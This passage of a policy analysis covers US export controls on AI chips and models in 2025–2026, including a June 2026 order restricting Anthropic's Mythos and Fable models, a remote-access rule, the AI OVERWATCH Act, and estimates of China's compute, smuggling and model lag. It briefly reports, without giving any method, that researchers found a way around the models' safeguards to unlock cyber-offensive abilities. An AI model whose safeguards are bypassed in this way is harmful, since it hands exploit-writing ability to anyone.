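No single aim easily explains these decisions. The H20 was no less useful to China in July 2025 than in April, and the H200 was so much more useful that neither side's negotiators could have ignored the difference. The trade relationship, however, had changed. Supporters of the H200 decision could argue that China was about to get comparable chips from Huawei anyway, and that selling chips one or two generations behind the best preserves both the American lead and American revenue. That policy is coherent and close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022, but it would also have justified leaving the H20 unrestricted.

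China accepted no limits on AI or on its own chipmaking in the truce, and its hesitation over the H200 suggests that American leverage is shrinking. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, but a government willing to withhold the chips from them to help domestic chipmakers will not offer much to get more.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. The letter was the first export control on an AI model itself. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

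Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press accounts of the reason. According to those accounts, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. This method could give anyone access to the models' full cybersecurity abilities, such as finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

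Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The export control therefore also cut off American companies and agencies that might have used the models to find and repair flaws.

The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for items that may reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using that regulation to cover every foreigner in every country.

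They also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that BIS did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

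On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the order for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

The partial exemption made some use of the delay by giving defenders a stronger model while others still lacked it, broadly in line with Toner's "adaptation buffer". However, this advantage lasted only four days and followed two weeks in which defenders had no access either. A planned staged release could have given them a head start without the shutdown.

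No general rule on AI models followed. Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing advanced models. On 26 June another developer said it had shown the government its new models in advance and, at officials' request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS could write a proper control instead, by publishing technical limits in a category it keeps for newly identified technologies. Five months later, however, BIS deleted its only category for model weights.

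Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company itself divided access to the successor model that November. The public can use the Fable version, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Companies and officials had therefore developed some habits that might last, but a future commerce secretary worried about a model would still have only the disputed letter as a precedent.

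### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent the American chips that they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre that begins serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

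The rule avoids the legal problem of the Anthropic order because it requires a license for the chip itself, depending on what the owner does with it, and does not treat renting a chip as an export. BIS has controlled physical goods by their use for decades. Still, Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that are networked to work as one. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. A company running that many at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which the Diffusion framework would have controlled a closed model's weights. The limit therefore applies to customers far smaller than those training the largest models. A company could apparently stay below it by renting from several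 unconnected data centres. This would work well for answering users' questions with a finished model, but would be awkward for training a large one, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case.

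The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, illustrates the weakness BIS was trying to fix. Its ownership moved to a new Singapore company three weeks after BIS banned sales to firms with Chinese headquarters, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Sellers could then ship to it without a licence because on paper it was not Chinese. US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. McGuire adds that the controls still do not stop Chinese companies from buying AI chips inside the United States.

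With this rule, BIS also finished repealing the Diffusion framework, but it brought back some of the framework's aims.

| Question | Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Rules from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where do chip sales need a licence? | Everywhere, with exceptions for partners and small orders | China and the countries added in 2023, plus five more |
| How many chips can a country buy? | Fixed allocations for most countries until 2027 | No fixed number |
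| Can Chinese companies rent chips abroad? | Conditions on training the largest models | Licence needed above 12 million TPP |
| Do closed models' weights need a licence? | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | No |

The new version is easier to defend to allies because it names the countries where BIS suspects diversion instead of ranking every country. But it has the same weakness as the earlier version, because the countries it covers need not consent. The Commerce Department can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security staff, and the department warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under the controls.

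The rule's origins do not suggest a settled system either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) The rule is also another interim one, open for comment until 19 January 2027.

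### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so members often attach other measures to it. The version for 2027 contains three such measures on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most relevant here because it sets a minimum length for a ban.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April 2026. It divides data-centre chips into "covered" ones, which Commerce could license for China after a pause, and more powerful "restricted" ones, which it could not. Restricted chips include Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. Nvidia's main chips would be classified as follows, based on its published specifications. The B200's density is approximate.

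| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment for China in the April text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Licence possible after the pause |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Licence possible after the pause |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Banned |

The limits for the banned group are a TPP of 21,000, or a density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Both limits are just above the H200's scores, so the bill largely accepts the cutoff Trump set in December 2025. The density limit would also stop Nvidia from selling a single die from the B200, a Blackwell chip with two dies. One die would have a TPP of about 18,000, which is under the TPP limit, but it would exceed the density limit.

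The bill is written to prevent Nvidia from designing chips to fall just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20. Chips first sold after 1 January 2026 are in the banned group if they reach the much lower limits of 2023, which start at a TPP of 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to score 20,999. The bill also covers any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more. This includes the H20, even though its TPP and density are under the other limits.

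Before approving any licence for a covered chip, Commerce would have to send Congress the application and wait 30 days, or 60 in late summer. It would also have to certify that the buyer did not and would not help China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in total computing power. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a House version from June, would also have let Congress block a sale by joint resolution. This power would add little, because the president can veto a joint resolution just as he can veto a bill. The June version would also have required the Defense Department to report each year on how the Chinese military uses AI.

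The bill also revives an idea from the Diffusion framework. It would let American companies ship chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence if they met security standards, passed annual audits and kept at least half their computing power in the United States.

The Chip Security Act would make companies check where their exported chips are. They can do this by timing a chip's replies to a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, there and back, must be within about 300 kilometres of it. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Networks are often slow, so a slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, and the method can't show who is using the chip. A House text from June, published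 by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have Commerce consult chip companies, security experts and universities on which methods are feasible and affordable.

The MATCH Act is meant to push allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking machines to China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the kind whose export the Dutch government has licensed since 2023.

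In July, when senators first agreed to add the three bills, China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Technology companies also opposed the bills, but support grew after Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified about chip smuggling on 3 December. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated. The next day, The Business Times reported that the House's final version included all three measures and that Congress was likely to pass them within days.

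### When an expiry date forces a review

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen examined laws that lapse unless the legislature renews them. His central point is that supporters of a temporary law have to build a new majority to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force if legislators do nothing.

If the president and 40 per cent of each chamber still support a ban, opponents cannot repeal a permanent one because they lack the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A temporary ban would still expire, because its supporters lack the majority needed to renew it.

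Gersen argues that temporary legislation is most useful when a danger is new, because legislators know little about it at first and may overreact. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more. It also gives them leverage over the executive, which usually knows more than they do and will want its powers renewed. Gersen therefore proposes a presumption in favour of temporary laws for newly recognised risks. AI chips in 2022 would have been a good candidate for such a law.

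A temporary law may be easier to pass because opponents expect another chance to defeat it, but legislators have to spend time on it again at each renewal. Interest groups can also lobby again, and legislators can again collect donations from them. Renewal can also become a habit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created several surveillance powers that were set to expire after about four years. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the rest repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months.

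The expiry date Congress set for the Export Administration Act of 1979 was an even clearer failure. Congress let the act lapse in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Presidents kept the export controls going by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Because the controls continued without the statute, the two sides in Congress did not have to settle their differences over them.

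An expiry date is therefore likely to force a review only if the restriction ends when nobody acts. Even then, the review may have little substance unless somebody has to produce evidence in time for it. The nuclear test law of 1992 did better than most here, because it required the president to provide a plan for reaching an international ban by the date the American restrictions became strict.

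### The end of the 18 months

The ban on Blackwell sales seems to fall short on both counts. The April text gives it no expiry date. Commerce must refuse every licence for restricted chips, and the only time limit is on its power to change the technical definitions, which it cannot use until 24 months after sending Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Banks's office reported in July that negotiators had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, so the 18 months is probably a shorter version of this waiting period.

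If so, nothing would lapse after 18 months. Commerce could leave the limits in place or raise them and allow Blackwell sales. To raise them, it would have to find that doing so would not harm national security, consult two congressional committees 30 days ahead, update the strategy and win a majority vote among the agencies that oversee export policy. Congress would not have to vote. This would reverse the arrangement Gersen describes, because the restriction would stay in place unless those who want to relax it secured a change.

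Alternatively, the statutory ban itself may end after 18 months, as the phrase "at least 18 months" might suggest. But the licence requirements BIS has built up since 2022 do not depend on the bill, so Blackwell chips would still need licences, and the president's officials would decide whether to grant them. On either reading, the executive regains a choice after 18 months, but nobody is required to decide whether the controls have worked.

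The bill does require a plan. The April text asks for much of the analysis that earlier controls lacked. The Victory Strategy would have to:

- compare Chinese and American chip production, with estimates for fiscal years 2026 and 2027
- estimate what China could do in AI using only chips it had made with its own tools
- judge whether China would slow its drive for self-reliance if it could buy American chips
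- recommend changes to American policy

An honest answer to the third point would settle much of the argument between Nvidia and its critics. An answer to the second would give Congress an estimate of how much the controls delay China.

The April and June texts set no deadline for the strategy and rely on an incentive instead: Commerce could not license even the H200 for China until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. An administration eager to sell chips would therefore write it quickly, perhaps too quickly, while one that preferred a full ban could leave it unfinished. The incomplete reports that Congress received on the supercomputer thresholds from 1999 to 2001 are a discouraging precedent.

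WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) gives the senator's summary of the December version. The summary keeps the strategy and the 18-month period but mentions no deadline for the strategy and no procedure for ending the period. The certifications it lists are also narrower than those in the April text. Commerce would have to confirm that sales do not reduce American supply, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised people remote access. The summary omits the April test of whether a sale would shrink the American lead in computing power.

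If the 18 months run from the bill's enactment in December 2026, they end in June 2028, five months before a presidential election. By then, Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2024, will be about three and a half years old, and Nvidia will be selling at least one newer generation. Officials could then permit Blackwell on the same reasoning they used to permit the H200 in 2025.

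## How much delay the chip controls have produced

If the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will have to estimate what China could do in AI using only its own chips. Public estimates on this question seem to conflict. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China's AI models "at parity" with those of the G7 countries and their partners, but found that the G7 and its partners dominate semiconductors. Dan Wang, writing three months later in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead in models at six to nine months.

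Part of the confusion comes from mixing up three different gaps.

| Gap | What it compares | Size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | AI chips made by Huawei and by Nvidia | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Total compute | Computing power in each country | The United States has about seven times as much |
| Model capability | The best released models from each country | China trails by about six to nine months |

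None of these gaps is itself the delay that the controls caused, since nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

### Chipmaking

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. In "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical computing speed, Epoch puts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei, its output by this measure is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

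Epoch got Huawei's total by adding up the memory it could obtain, since high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what limits its production.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

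Only 16 per cent of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory controls will therefore take about two years to have their full effect, and measurements made in 2025 would have shown a much smaller one.

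Huawei is also constrained by manufacturing. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. Because SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, it has to expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Epoch does not expect Chinese companies to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

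SMIC also has to throw away many chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give its reported yield, the share of chips that work, as below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Yield falls quickly as chips get larger. In a simple model, if defects occur at random with density D, the share of dies of area A without a defect is

yield = e^(−D × A).

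If we assume, for illustration, a density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 26 per cent for a die of 665 square millimetres and 45 per cent for one of 400. Huawei made almost exactly this change between the 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC, and the 950, which has two of about 400 and depends much more on SMIC. As a result, the 950 has about half the calculating speed of an H100 at 8-bit precision, while the older 910C has about three-quarters.

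Epoch estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Nvidia's B200 came out in late 2024, and the first Huawei Ascend chip likely to come close to it is due in late 2028.

These figures are based on Huawei alone as a proxy for China's industry, although Cambricon, Alibaba and others also design AI chips. They are also based on speeds on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes its real performance worse. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Blablová and Rahman found a threefold gap between the best Chinese and Western chips in July 2025, while Epoch now finds a nearly sevenfold one. The later figure reflects a newer Nvidia chip, but also a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit calculations, which Nvidia's chips do especially fast. In memory speed per dollar, which matters for running finished models,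 Huawei's 950DT may equal Nvidia's B300.

### Total compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* measures total compute by combining customs records with figures for domestic production. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. This agrees with Wang's roughly sevenfold American advantage.

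In November 2026 Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They worked from satellite images in four steps:

1. They counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat these could remove. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the chips can draw.
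2. They left out one zone that had too little cooling for AI chips.
3. They looked for signs that the remaining buildings were running, such as vapour over a cooling tower or the blur of a moving fan.
4. They assumed that the working buildings held the Ascend chips Huawei had sold about four months earlier.

Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100s in computing power. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will bring the Horinger site to 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026, and that one more will bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

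Satellite images don't show which chips a data centre contains, so the 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2. But comparing the largest sites is a better guide to who can train the largest models than to total compute, because a country can run finished models in many smaller data centres. At least two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and TechNode (2026) reported that the AI company DeepSeek plans one in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek does not plan to train models on them.

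H100-equivalents can also understate what China's chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported H20s equal to about 220,000 H100s in calculating speed before the April 2025 ban. Each H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's calculating speed, so that was nearly 1.5 million chips. Measured by memory speed, the same chips equal about 1.75 million H100s.

### Smuggled and rented chips

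Epoch's smuggling study estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The 90 per cent range was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One half of the estimate starts from reported cases of missing or diverted chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. The next largest involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went there. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch then assumes that public cases account for about a quarter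 of all smuggling. After discounting for false reports and failed shipments, it gets a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

For the other half of its estimate, Epoch looked at the market inside China. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The number of sellers and the sales per seller are both very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips.

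The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they might agree by chance. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. This is similar to Epoch's 169,000 but only weakly confirms it, because Epoch borrowed much of its market model from CNAS. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, identified actual users by tracing at least 56 restricted chips, a tiny number, to Chinese universities and research institutes.

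If a third of China's compute is smuggled, a sevenfold American advantage in compute would be about tenfold without smuggling, so enforcement matters about as much as many of the rule changes since 2022. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its blacklist on 23 November 2026, months after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials pressed for it, according to Rhodium Group.

Renting may be an even larger source of compute for Chinese developers. In October 2026, the Russian technology site ServerNews relayed a South China Morning Post report that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire output. Customs records count these chips in the country where they are located, and so overstate the compute gap Chinese developers face.

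The Carnegie Endowment (May 2026) pointed out that BIS could already restrict such rentals through conditions on chip exports but had not done so. It suggested that Washington might want to keep seeing what Chinese companies were doing and to keep some leverage over them. The November rule now requires a licence for most large rentals. The 2.8 million forecast predates that rule and may be too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government will not know how much compute China uses, or how it gets around the controls, until providers have to identify their customers.

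### Models

The most useful measure of the gap in models comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. No developer runs its model on every test, and an average would favour models that had taken the easy ones. Epoch therefore estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a simple version, a model with ability C should get a score of

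1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test with difficulty D, where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should get half of it right. Epoch can then compare two models that share few tests, and see when an American model first reached the level of a given Chinese one.

By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

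The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends on details such as which dates are compared. Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model in July 2025 with an index score of 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so the gap is seven months counting from the announcement and three counting from the release. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores also overlap. The gap was clearer by December 2025, when DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6, still below o3, while the best American models had passed 150.

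Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a very different impression, with an American lead of only 2.7 per cent. This figure comes from a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the difference d between two ratings predicts how often the stronger model wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If the best model has a rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 39 points, and users should prefer that model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage has little meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Users also ask many ordinary questions that both models answer well, whereas Epoch's index includes hard tests of mathematics and programming. A Chinese model can therefore satisfy most users and still be more than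 half a year behind on difficult work.

The newest estimates are at or slightly above Epoch's average. Wang's estimate of six to nine months dates from mid-November 2026. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. Brookings puts the gap at "several months or more". Some signs point the other way. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the July release of the Chinese open model Kimi K3 revived the policy debate.

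### How months can separate models when compute differs sevenfold

A sevenfold difference in compute sounds much larger than a seven-month difference in models. The two are easier to reconcile when the compute ratio is expressed in time. Suppose that more chips and better algorithms together make the leading developers' training ten times as effective each year. A developer with one-seventh of the compute, using the same algorithms, would then be behind by

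12 × log₁₀(7) ≈ 10 months.

The gap shrinks if the follower uses compute more efficiently than the leader. If the follower needs only a third as much compute as the leader for the same result, the gap falls to about four and a half months. The growth rate and the efficiency advantage are invented, but they show why a large shortage of chips need not put China years behind.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines such savings. It argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders, since experiments also need compute and the richest companies can pay researchers more. Copying published ideas helps, but the leaders can copy them too. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

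Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest. An Alibaba model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, although a much smaller version scored only 28.9. A developer may need only about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, for distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation can shorten China's lag but cannot put China ahead, because it works only once the stronger model is available.

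The gap between American and Chinese models is, on its own, a weak test of the chip controls. A small gap could mean that the controls failed and Chinese developers have plenty of chips, but it could also exist when the controls work perfectly, if Chinese developers can learn from American models over the internet.

### From gaps to delay

If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months now and would have trailed by three without the controls, the controls have delayed them by four months. If they would have trailed by seven months anyway, the controls have caused no delay. This assumes that the controls did not change how fast American developers moved.

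Some gap would probably have existed anyway. Brookings lists limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The controls may explain part of that revenue gap, because a company short of chips cannot serve as many customers, but Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

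The gap between American and Chinese models sets a rough upper limit on the delay. The controls cannot have delayed China's released models by more than the whole gap, unless China would have overtaken the United States without them. The gap has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14. A delay of a few months seems more likely than no delay or a delay as long as the whole gap.

In chipmaking the delay is probably much longer. Before October 2022, Chinese designers could have their chips made by TSMC. That year one of them, Biren, introduced the BR100, which had a rated 16-bit speed of 1,024 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the 989 of Nvidia's H100. The controls cut Biren off from TSMC, and the chip never reached mass production. In late 2026 Huawei's best chip is years behind Nvidia's. Despite the BR100's rating, Biren might not have been able to compete with Nvidia,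 whose software was far better. But access to TSMC would have removed the manufacturing problem that now holds Huawei back, so the controls plausibly account for most of the gap between individual Chinese and Nvidia chips.

For total compute, Rhodium has modelled the effects of looser and tighter controls.

| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | American advantage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 to 5 times |
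| Strict limits on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 5 to 17 times |

The ranges for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production, which is the most important factor by then under the strict policy. For 2027, the American lead in compute is sevenfold under the looser policy and twelvefold under the strict one. If American compute is the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have about 1.7 times as much compute under the looser policy. The strict policy would therefore delay them by about nine months if their compute doubles every year, or about six months if it triples. These estimates compare two possible future policies, so they do not show how much compute China would have had without any controls since 2022.

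The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By that estimate, withholding them would set China's chip supply back at least two years. But the estimate assumes that Beijing would let companies buy that many, which it has been reluctant to do. At one point in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had licences and orders but had not shipped any H200s. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told them to keep Nvidia hardware outside the country.

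### Effects on American and Chinese companies

Economists have measured the effects of export controls on companies more directly than the effects on national capability. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers had been put on Washington's export blacklists with similar companies that had no such customers, before and after each listing. The affected suppliers' shares lost about 2.5 per cent relative to the returns expected from market movements, or $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. Their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They dropped Chinese customers, including some not on any list, and the study found little sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers at home or in allied countries.

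The design isolates the cost of a listing well because different suppliers lost customers at different times. But many listings came before the AI chip rules, and the AI boom has since given Nvidia more orders than it can easily fill, so 2.5 per cent would be a poor estimate of Nvidia's loss.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, by Han, Jiang and Mei, uses patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field over the first two decades of the century. Greater separation was associated with more patents but lower productivity and market value among Chinese companies. This fits the idea that companies cut off from foreign technology invent more but perform worse. However, the finding is a correlation, and most of the data came before the chip controls, so it cannot show how much those controls changed.

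### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance

The Cipher Brief accepts that the controls delayed China but argues that they also created a Chinese innovation system that no longer depends on the West. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90 per cent before the controls to about half by May 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei then overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as the largest source of new AI computing power in China. Nvidia said in its 2026 annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

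Market share is weak evidence of technical progress, since Huawei moved ahead largely because official Nvidia sales stopped, first under American rules and then under Chinese ones. The chips Chinese developers use when they have a choice are better evidence. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

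More recent claims are stronger. DeepSeek announced in April 2026 that it had optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats how close China is to training leading models entirely on its own hardware as an open question. Optimising a model to run on a chip is much easier than training it there, and DeepSeek's plan to use its 160,000 Ascends only for running models suggests the company still sees a difference between the two.

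Some growth in Chinese chipmaking would have happened without the AI chip controls. China's 2017 AI plan already listed hardware as a weak point, and Huawei introduced its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The controls brought Huawei more customers, whose complaints help it find and fix faults in its software. Epoch thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, although it is still years behind Nvidia's.

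The ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but the limits on lithography and memory keep it from making enough chips for them. This may be why China's self-reliance looks advanced when measured by market share but limited when measured by output. This could change if memory production grows as planned. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, may increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even on very optimistic assumptions, Epoch expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be no more than about 18 per cent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

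Huawei probably has more customers, more experience and worse chips than it would have had without the controls. If Washington lifted the controls on tools and memory now, Huawei would still have the added customers and experience, which is a reason to be cautious about trading those controls away.

### How the value of delay depends on AI timelines

Delaying Chinese models by a few months could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what happens in those months. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the whole dispute as one about timelines. In February 2026 Brookings argued that looser controls make sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is not near. The United States would then have time to earn money from sales to China and keep Chinese developers dependent on its technology. Tight controls would give up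 both for a lead that might disappear before it mattered.

Forecasts have moved against that premise since February. On 10 November 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down substantially. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Huawei would then still be years behind in chips, and the American advantage in compute would be near its peak.

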